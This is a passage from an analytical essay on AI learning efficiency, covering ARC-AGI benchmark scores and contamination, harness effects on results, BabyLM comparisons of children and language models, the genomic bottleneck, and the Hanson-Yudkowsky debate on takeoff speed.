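Language models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of increasing pretraining. Scores rose sharply only with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o3, among the first of these, scored 87.5%, which Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes him, then asks whether the result showed that o3 was intelligent or that the test was a limited measure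 of intelligence.

One reason for doubt is that o3 had already trained on puzzles of this kind. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that, according to OpenAI, the tested version had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. This was allowed, because Chollet had published many of the puzzles for training, and the 87.5% score came from hidden ones. But people who find these puzzles easy usually haven't worked through hundreds of them first.

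CompressARC comes closest to holding experience fixed. It has no pretraining and uses data from only one puzzle at a time. It searches for the shortest description of the whole puzzle, including the missing answer, because the right answer should fit the pattern and make the description shorter. The length of this description is a practical analogue of Kolmogorov complexity. ARC Prize gave CompressARC third place in its 2025 awards for research papers.

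The other small models have seen more puzzles but hardly anything else. Mithil Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on a home graphics card. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, he reports that it matched the Tiny Recursive Model on the public evaluation set. Vakde works on ARC-AGI because he wants to improve sample efficiency. He likes ARC-AGI-1 partly because every concept in its evaluation puzzles also appears in its training puzzles. That makes it good for comparing learning methods, but a less demanding test of how a system handles new concepts.

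Cognizant, an IT company, built a model with 75 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Many language models have thousands of times as many. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) attributes the score to fitting the model closely to the problem:

- Each cell comes with its row and column, so the model doesn't have to discover that the grid has two dimensions.
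- The training puzzles include recoloured, rotated and enlarged copies, which teach the model that a rule usually survives such changes.
- The model learns to predict four cells ahead instead of one, which raised its score from about 70% to 76%.
- Hand-written checks throw out answers that break a relationship shared by all the examples, such as the ratio between the sizes of the two grids.

Most of these are priors in Chollet's sense. The model started with no knowledge of the world, but its designers knew a lot about ARC puzzles. Its score is therefore good evidence that a system can do well on ARC-AGI-1 without much pretraining or computation, but weaker evidence about how well the system learns.

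The second test separates the systems more clearly. Cognizant's model fell to about 17%, Vakde's to 7% and CompressARC to about 4%. The best entry in the 2025 competition, from a team at the chip company Nvidia, got 24% on the private set with a larger model and many artificially generated puzzles. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says competition entries have a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, about 42 cents a puzzle. Opus 5 had no such limit and scored 90.4% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

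So the systems with the least pretraining lost most of their score when the rules became more complicated, while Opus 5, which had a huge amount, lost little. The scores alone don't show whether pretraining taught Opus 5 to reason in several steps about anything or whether its developers had it practise on puzzles like these.

### Contamination without leaked answers

Contamination usually means that test items, or close variants of them, are in the training data. Keeping puzzles hidden protects a test against memorized answers, but the hidden puzzles can still closely resemble the public ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could exploit this resemblance. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC style and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could cover the likely puzzles so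 densely that the hidden ones would hardly be new to the model.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the leading models on both of the first two tests, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles are stored as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. The instructions to the model didn't mention ARC-AGI or the colours, yet it correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning.

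This is strong evidence that Gemini's training included ARC data, but much weaker evidence about how much the exposure helped. The colour code is public, and a model could have learned it from a few web pages or programs without training on any puzzles. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train two versions of a model, one with ARC-like material and one without, and compare their scores.

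The paper's proposed remedy is to make hidden puzzles differ in kind from published ones, and ARC Prize applied this in its third test.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

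The designers avoided letters, numbers, real-world pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the other games in the test. To check that two of their games differed enough, they asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. Random button presses should complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though the designers were less strict about the opening levels.

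Only 25 of the games are public. The semi-private and fully private sets have 55 each, and they are harder and use mostly different mechanics.

ARC Prize tested people at a centre in San Francisco, paying them about $130 for 90 minutes and another $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the test only if at least two of them completed every level. This is the basis for ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is not a claim about the average person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145, or about 42%, were successful. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest did.

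### The efficiency score

A player's score on a level depends on the number of actions it takes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

Suppose the human figure is 10 actions. A system that takes 12 actions scores (10 ÷ 12)², or 69%, and one that takes 100 actions scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. In practice the second system would score zero, because ARC Prize stops each run at five times the human median to save money.

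ARC Prize originally set the human figure at the second-best tester's number of actions and capped the score for each level at 100%. It found that one lucky choice by a tester could set an unreasonable standard, so it switched to the median. It also raised the cap to 115% so that an excellent player could make up for one poor level. The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it represents a more successful player than is typical.

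Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that plays the first three levels perfectly and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. The final result is the average over all games.

Because of the squaring, a system could finish every level and still score only 7.8% if it used 3.6 times as many actions as the human median. Cutting this to 1.26 times would bring its score to about 63%, an eightfold rise from a less than threefold improvement in efficiency. Real scores also reflect unfinished levels, but the example shows why a steep rise on this scale can exaggerate the change in a system's behaviour.

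Actions are a reasonable measure of experience, since each one gives the player new information about the game, but they don't measure computation. A model can think for any length of time between moves, and the score doesn't count that time.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at launch, with 0.50% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, got 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models often noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, or beat a level without understanding why. Sometimes they mistook a game for a different one from their training data. In those cases prior knowledge hurt them, as it had hurt the people who walked straight to the princess in the game with hidden rewards.

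Scores then rose quickly. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post on Alberto's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores, each with a different harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may use during a test. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter.

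ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. According to R&D World, this run used the Provider Adapter, and Astra made 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Astra wrote logical rules describing how each game worked and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan moves.

ARC Prize credited Opus 5's better logical reasoning for the earlier jump to 30%. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was the first of these models developed after the test's format became public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar games without seeing the hidden ones, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

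Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, offers a partial check. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and only tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on a particular kind of game, but notes that his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice. Opus 5 still improved on Witness, so better reasoning may also have contributed.

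No comparable check is available for Astra. Its score is harder to explain by familiarity with the public games alone, because the hidden games mostly use other mechanics. But a company that can generate thousands of varied games could prepare a model for many mechanics that no public game contains.

### Memory and the harness

OpenAI had complained about ARC Prize's set-up before Astra came out. Its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems that GPT-5.6 Sol faced. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 grids, while a person takes around 50 actions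 to complete one level of a public game.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other summarizes a long record instead of cutting it off. With these settings, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

This is a strong objection to treating the original set-up as neutral. The human testers could remember what they had thought a minute earlier, and nobody counts that as outside help. A low score without memory still shows how the model performs under that restriction, but customers don't use the model that way.

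The comparison with Opus 5 that OpenAI invited is less convincing. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score comes from the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones used for Opus 5. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with better memory.

Chollet welcomed OpenAI's work on the settings. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes results from two setups. The Standard harness lets any model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

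*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the difference was large for Astra. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none. With the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, it scored 62.7% and cost more to run. Constantin also criticizes the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

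Constantin's title is an overstatement, though. Sol had the same two memory features in OpenAI's experiment and got 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra got 99.9% on the harder hidden ones. Most of that gap must come from the models. The adapter keeps a model's earlier conclusions available but contains no advice on how to win.

Some harnesses do contain such advice, or at least a strategy that suits certain games. Researchers at Duke University built one that let Opus 4.6 write Python programs to search through its record of a game. They designed it around three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on all 25, most of which the researchers hadn't been able to see. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of TR87 from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

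The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that specially engineered harnesses work on games their designers have seen and don't carry over to others. Its example doesn't quite support this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was one of the three games the Duke team designed its harness for, yet the harness helped enormously with TR87 and not at all with BP35. BP35 is also harder for people: only two of 14 testers finished it, compared with six of 12 for TR87. The result is better evidence that how much a harness helps can vary greatly from task to task, which is a good reason not to credit a high score entirely to the model.

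For this reason, ARC Prize lists such harnesses on a separate leaderboard from its official one. The line between the two leaderboards may move. The paper predicts that the most general ideas in harnesses will be built into commercial models, as happened with reasoning, which began as a prompting technique.

### How much was really fixed

ARC-AGI-3 controls some things well. People and models get the same minimal instructions, neither has seen the hidden games, and the score counts their actions in the same way. Models receive each picture as text, which may put them at a disadvantage, but Astra's result suggests that it isn't a serious one.

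Other things vary a lot. The models' pretraining included discussions of a great many games and puzzles, and their developers may also have trained them on thousands of similar games. Some of the human testers had presumably played many video games, but ARC Prize didn't select or match testers for experience. Thinking time doesn't count against models or people. A model's memory depends on its harness, and a person's depends on their brain.

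Restricting a test to core knowledge protects test-takers with few priors, because they need no other knowledge to solve it. But test-takers with more priors can still use them. Pretrained language models have far more, so by Chollet's rule the test isn't meant for them.

The meaning of Astra's score therefore depends on whether we count pretraining as a prior or as experience. If pretraining is a prior, the score shows that the finished model can learn an unfamiliar game of this type in about as few moves as a fairly good human player, or fewer. That ability is impressive, and the leading models in March almost entirely lacked it. If pretraining is experience, the test hardly measures the quantity in Chollet's formula, because ARC Prize counts only the moves in the game. CompressARC is the better guide to that quantity, and its scores are far lower.

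Astra was also more expensive than the human testers. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid the testers less than $20 a game. The gap may not last, because prices for a given level of AI performance tend to fall, but Astra does not yet match the testers' efficiency if computing is counted.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. When the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, wrote in a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize still declined to call the model AGI because, as R&D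 World reports, the games are bounded and deterministic, whereas real problems are open-ended.

Each version of the test has lasted less time than the one before, and each time the organisation has found that something was missing. A critic could call this moving the goalposts, but the paper said in advance that the tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that new versions would be necessary as the gap changed. A test like this is more informative when systems fail it. A model that can't learn a simple game that an untrained person can learn clearly lacks something, but one that learns 55 such games may still fail where goals are vague, feedback takes months or the rules change during play.

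The refusal is consistent with the definition, but it weakens the claim that the test isolates learning ability, because ARC Prize evidently thinks that a system can reach human-level efficiency on new games without human-level learning.

Scores with comparable harnesses rose from about 0.5% to 62.7% in roughly half a year, and that speed matters for takeoff whichever explanation of the rise is right. If the rise came mainly from a more general ability to form and test hypotheses, developers can improve that ability quickly by changing how they train a model, without waiting for much new data from the world. That would support forecasts of fast takeoff, because the same ability should help with research.

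If the main cause was practice on generated games, progress could be just as fast in any field where a machine can invent problems and check the answers, and much slower elsewhere. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper leans towards this view of reasoning models in general. It argues that they can automate a field only if their pretraining covers it well and something can verify their answers exactly, and that collecting the knowledge and building the verifiers is expensive. The paper dates from when the best model scored 0.50%, and Astra's success in games with few familiar features is some evidence against its argument. But the games have a built-in verifier, since a player always finds out at once whether it has completed a level.

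## Children and language models: the same language from very different amounts of data

The models that did best on ARC-AGI-3 were trained on an enormous amount of text before they played any of its games, and the test's efficiency score did not count that training. We can include training data when we compare how children and language models learn language, because both learn to produce fluent sentences and researchers have rough figures for how many words each takes in first.

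### The size of the gap

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an estimate that children hear about 13,000 words a day. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses an older, higher estimate of about 30,000. Over twelve years, these come to 57 million and 131 million words. A child who also reads for an hour a day from the age of six, at 150 words a minute, reads another 20 million by twelve.

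Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or between 200,000 and 470,000 for each word a twelve-year-old has heard. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model from 2022, on well over 10,000 words for each word a 13-year-old has heard, according to the website of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. The gap has therefore grown around twentyfold since then.

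These ratios overstate how much less efficient the models are. Qwen3's text covers 119 languages and much mathematics and code, and no twelve-year-old has learned all of that. A fairer comparison would use the amount of text a model needs to match a child's abilities. For common points of grammar, BabyLM's results suggest that this amount is far below 27 trillion words.

### Eyes, hands and questions

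Word counts leave out what children learn by seeing, hearing, touching and moving. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models.

But most of the visual data in LeCun's estimate is redundant, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, and little of it helps with grammar. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and still grew up to write books. So vision may help children learn what words mean, but they can evidently acquire a language without most of that data.

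*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no BabyLM entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' own baseline models. This is weak evidence about children, because a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for a world that a child can move around in. The organisers also say that the image data they supplied, already processed by another program, may have held the entries back.

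Children also choose much of their own experience. They point at things, ask what they are and try out sentences on people who correct them. In 2025, BabyLM ran a track that let a small model learn by interacting with a larger one. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story and the larger one scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. No entry in that track did better than the best models trained on text without interaction.

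Some children also learn language while hearing very little speech addressed to them. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites a study of such children among the Tsimane of Bolivia. It also cites evidence that speech addressed to the child matters a good deal for learning English, so the importance of such speech may vary from place to place.

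### What fits in a genome

Children may also need fewer words because they are born knowing more, but the human genome limits how much. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits, so it can hold about 775 megabytes. The brain has around 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections. Identifying the neuron at the far end of one connection takes about 36 bits, so a complete wiring diagram would fill about 450 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

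The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argued that genes must encode rules for wiring a brain because they have no room to specify each connection. He thought this could be an advantage, since rules short enough to fit have to be fairly general. He also argued that animals owe far more of their abilities to these inherited rules than to clever learning. A colt, for example, can walk within hours of birth. He and his colleagues later trained small networks to generate the starting connections of much larger ones, which performed well before any training of their own.

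People disagree about how much of the 775 megabytes to count. Much of the genome has no known role in building a brain. Someone interested in language might count only what separates us from chimpanzees, which don't learn to talk. The two genomes differ at roughly 35 million single letters (less than 10 megabytes), plus insertions and deletions. But this may leave out too much, because a talent for tracking objects or guessing what others intend could help a child learn to talk even if chimpanzees have it too.

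The genome's size is also a poor guide to the value of what it encodes. It was shaped by selection over an enormous number of animals, and a very good learning algorithm might take up only a few kilobytes however long it took to find. So the genome's small size hardly limits how good a baby's learning algorithm can be, though it does limit how many facts the baby can inherit. Children also have advantages that don't come from their DNA, including parents who already speak a language.

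Ilya Sutskever made a version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, where he said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He found it plausible that evolution gave us strong priors for vision and movement, but language, mathematics and programming seemed to him too recent for that. He therefore took people's quickness at them as a sign that people are better learners in general. The argument works well against the claim that people inherit a large stock of grammar or algebra, but less well against the claim that they inherit old, general priors that help with new subjects, as the concept of an object helped people with unfamiliar video games.

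Pretraining can give a language model far more information than evolution gave us, so its trillions of words should count as the model's experience. A defender of language models might disagree on the grounds that pretraining does for them what evolution did for us, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has called pretraining a crappy form of evolution. But a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, about 260 times as much as the human genome. That is enough to store whole encyclopedias, while evolution could not pass on a single word. Ignoring where a system's knowledge came from is fair only when judging a finished model, though *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* takes the view that only the end result matters.

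### Models raised on a child's ration

BabyLM entrants may train on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in the other. They can use the organisers' mixture of transcribed speech, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles, or assemble their own corpus. Since 2025, a model may go through a full-sized corpus only about ten times. Children hear each sentence once, though the organisers acknowledge that children may also learn from remembering it.

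The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one respect, such as "the dogs by the gate bark" and "the dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50% on every test in this table. The first three scores come from Bazin and colleagues. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) reports the last score, which comes from the competition's public leaderboard.

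| Test | What it covers | Model | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Common grammar | GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81% |
| BLiMP | Common grammar | GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| PoSH-Bench | Rarer constructions that linguists cite as evidence of innate grammar | GPT-2 | 10 million words | 65% |
| EWoK | Everyday knowledge of the world | Best entry of 2026 so far | 100 million words | About 60% |

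Adults judging the BLiMP pairs individually were right about 90% of the time, and 96% when the researchers pooled their answers. A model can therefore come close to an individual adult on common grammar after reading about as much as a child hears. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP but fell well short of it on tests of understanding.

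Progress has been slow lately. GPT-BERT won in 2024, and the organisers entered new versions of it as baselines in 2025. In the 100-million-word track, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the best new entry averaged 58.4. In the smaller track, a new entry won narrowly, 58.3 to 57.3. Many teams tried showing their models easy text before hard text, but this has not helped consistently. Changing the network's design or what it had to predict worked better.

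The 2026 workshop is due to meet in late October, so the only results so far are on the leaderboard. A model by Brasoveanu and colleagues ranks sixth of 55 in the larger track. An ordinary language model combines information about each word with information from the other words it attends to. Theirs also has a separate channel that represents how two words are related, regardless of which words they are. The idea comes partly from a finding that seven-month-old babies can learn a pattern such as ABA from a few made-up words and recognise it in new ones. When the model was trained on 10 million words, the channel improved its grammar, but making the channel larger didn't improve it further. The design is a prior in the sense used here, and an engineer can add it without supplying any facts about the world.

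### What still separates them from children

Bazin and colleagues point out that children have adult-like grammar by age five, after about 50 million words. Models with that much training still fail on constructions that rarely turn up in speech to children. For example, to turn "the boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, a learner has to move the "is" that belongs to the main clause. Moving the first "is" instead gives "is the boy who smiling is tall?", a kind of mistake that linguists report children hardly ever make. Small models score barely above chance on questions of this kind, and increasing their training data from 10 to 50 million words doesn't help.

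Language models have more trouble learning meaning than grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their grasp of meaning and of the world improved less than it did in models trained on artificially generated text. That may be because people seldom tell toddlers what they can already see. If so, the lack of senses would limit a model's grasp of meaning more than its grammar.

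The kind of text a model trains on also seems to matter little. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues cite, GPT-2 did equally well on BLiMP whether it trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Few people would expect the same of children. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and models learn in different ways, and that these results don't refute the argument that children need innate grammar. The results don't prove that argument either, since a better general learner might succeed where GPT-2 failed.

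Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, found another difference. He used parents' reports on the words that 1,841 children could say, at ages from 8 to 36 months, and modelled each child's ability as:

ability = starting efficiency + κ × log(age ÷ reference age) + constant

The odds that a child says a given word depend on the child's ability minus the word's difficulty. If children only accumulated evidence at a steady rate, κ, the exponent on age, would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. With κ at 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 2,000. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

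Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech recorded around children. The models' κ was close to 1. Each further word of training helped in the same proportion as before, and the models showed no sign of getting better at learning words.

Part of the children's acceleration may have nothing to do with learning from words, because the data cover only what children say, and their control of speech improves over the same months. Their memory and processing speed also mature. But Frank also thinks that children learn to learn, using the words and grammar they already have to work out new ones. If he is right, a child's learning ability comes partly from experience, and no measure could separate the two completely, even in people.

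### The argument from the data advantage

The gap leads some people to doubt that learning ability is worth measuring in machines at all. Their argument comes in three versions:

- With enough data, almost no test is new to a model.
- Pretraining is what gives a model its ability to learn from a few examples, so the data create the very thing the measure is supposed to isolate.
- A machine can always have more data, so a comparison at equal data describes no real system.

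The claim that nothing is new to a well-read model goes beyond contamination, since it doesn't depend on test items having leaked. One way to check it is to remove a whole subject from the training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. No such model has come close, but researchers have begun to build models with early cut-off dates.

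Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released a language model called talkie in 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and trained on English text from before 1931. They showed it a few programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, and asked it to write others. It got some right, mostly single lines or small changes to the examples, and did far worse than a similar model trained on the modern web. So it could learn a little about a subject entirely new to it, and most of the modern model's skill at programming came from having read programs. The test is imperfect because libraries sometimes misdate documents, which lets some later text into the training data. Talkie also trained on about 260 billion tokens, well over a thousand times as many words as a child encounters growing up.

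A model can also have seen the methods a test requires during training, even if it hasn't seen the answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimated which documents in a sample of pretraining text most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, they usually didn't contain the answer but often showed how to solve that kind of problem, for instance with a formula or code. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type.

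Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues had more control over the data in their 2024 work on school mathematics. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained, and the models went on to solve problems with more steps than any in training. Both studies suggest that models learn procedures and generalize them to new cases, though the new cases were close to the training data. With more training text, more test problems resemble something in the training data, but a model's correct answers are still not all recall. A tester can find out how far a model generalizes by using problems that differ more from those in training.

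There is good evidence that pretraining creates the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. BabyLM's organisers looked into testing their models by prompting but gave up, because the ability doesn't emerge reliably from so little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which induction heads, which are necessary for learning from a prompt, formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads are the parts of a network that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. The abilities that pretraining creates can be quite general. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* mentions that GPT-2, pretrained only on text, can learn to identify images reasonably well with most of its network unchanged.

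But a model can learn to pick up new words quickly from much less data. Wang, Jiang, Linzen and Lake (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained a model on a child-sized corpus by repeatedly giving it a few sentences containing an unfamiliar word and having it produce another sentence using that word. It became about as good at picking up new words as a model pretrained on vastly more text. The amount of data a system needs before it can learn quickly therefore depends on the training method, and researchers can measure that amount and try to reduce it. They have to say whether they are measuring the training method or the finished model, because the two are different learners.

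This result covers a single skill, the one the training exercised. A large model learns from prompts about almost anything, and nobody has shown that a child-sized corpus can produce the same breadth.

The complaint that comparisons at equal data are unrealistic is partly right. Companies don't limit their models to 100 million words, and customers have no reason to care how a model would perform if they did. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out another problem, which is that when a model is trained on so little text, what it learns depends mostly on its built-in biases, including its architecture and the way training adjusts it. A high BabyLM score may therefore reflect well-chosen priors as much as good learning.

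Still, more data is not always available. Nobody can give a model another trillion words about a disease that doctors identified last month, or about a company's new product. Many languages have little written text, and BabyLM's organisers hope that their methods will help with those. Equal-data comparisons help predict how a system will do in such cases, which make up most of research. Forecasting a takeoff that outpaces data collection therefore requires knowing how machines learn from little data, even if no company would choose to limit its product's training data.

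### A small core with little memorized knowledge

Karpathy has suggested that a model might keep its ability to learn with most of its knowledge removed. He calls what would be left a "cognitive core", a small model that lacks encyclopedic knowledge but is good at reasoning and using tools. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that today's models remember too much, and that this may hold them back because they rely on memorized text when they should be reasoning. People remember text badly, which he thinks forces them to look for general patterns. He guessed that a good core might eventually need only about a billion parameters, and would look up facts as needed.

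An experiment published later that month gives him some support. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire removed the parts of models' weights used mainly for recitation. The edited models could no longer repeat much of the text they had memorized, but they reasoned about as well as before and could still answer factual questions when given the relevant passage. They also got worse at arithmetic, which we might expect to count as reasoning, perhaps because they had been remembering sums instead of working them out.

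The small models trained on ARC puzzles are less encouraging, since they lost most of their score on ARC-AGI-2. BabyLM's models have a similar weakness, with respectable grammar but very little understanding. Neither is a fair test of Karpathy's idea, though, because he doesn't propose to train the core on little data. Developers could first train a large model on all the data, then transfer only the general methods to a small one.

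The evidence since Sutskever's interview is also mixed. Frank's results from August 2026 fit Sutskever's view that models learn less well than people, at least for small models learning words. A few weeks later, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the human testers. It had already had a vast amount of pretraining, so it could be a poor learner of language from scratch and still learn games quickly once trained.

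If a cognitive core is possible, how developers would make one matters for takeoff. Anyone with a copy of a core could give it new facts to look up, and improving it might mostly take software work. But if the only way to make a core is to distil it from a model trained on trillions of words, each better core may first require a better-trained large model. Developers would then have to wait for data before the core exists instead of after. A child's brain shows that a learner can become fluent in a language from about 50 million words, but nobody yet knows how to build such a learner.

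## The rise of the human species: better brains or accumulated knowledge

A child who learns a language from 50 million words depends on the earlier generations who invented it. Earlier generations also developed most other human skills, so it is hard to tell how much of our success comes from our ability to learn. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. A hundred thousand years ago, humans were still hunting and gathering in small groups. There are now more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees.

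Both sides of the debate about takeoff speed cite the rise of the human species. If a few changes to the brain caused it, a few changes to an AI's software might have a similar effect. If the cause was knowledge that people gathered over thousands of generations, better software alone might achieve much less.

### Architecture or content?

Yudkowsky debated this in late 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small features that developers can add or share separately).

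Yudkowsky thought that brain architecture mattered most, and that a small difference in brains can make an enormous difference to what a species achieves. He illustrated this with a dialogue set long before the first cities, in which a sceptic argues that hominids can't pull far ahead of chimpanzees. Because the two share 95% of their genes, the sceptic expects chimpanzees to be 95% as good at trading ideas.

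In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed that each improvement in our ancestors' minds had led to the next. Apes that modelled other minds became better at modelling their own, which helped them develop language. Language made politics possible, which gave clever individuals an advantage. He admitted that the order is hard to tell from fossils and that he was generalizing from a single case.

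Hanson thought the main human advantage was the ability to accumulate insights through culture. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of their live debate in 2011, he argued that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support to cross a threshold. In humans, that support came from language, free hands and wide-ranging travel. Chimpanzees have some culture but never reached the threshold, and they couldn't copy humans well enough to catch up. Hanson concluded that the human lead required no big advance in brain architecture.

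Yudkowsky believed in thresholds too. His example was the first nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom caused an average of k others to split. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, but at k = 1.0006 the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. So the two men could agree that a small change had set off a feedback loop and still disagree about whether the change was in the brain.

They also disagreed about who would benefit from a breakthrough in AI. Hanson pointed out that chimpanzees couldn't acquire human genes, whereas inventions spread from one human group to another. He expected AI developers to copy each other's advances too, so no project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that people couldn't install an improved brain algorithm in their own heads. That is a good reason to worry about humans falling behind AI, but it doesn't show that one AI would get far ahead of other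 AIs.

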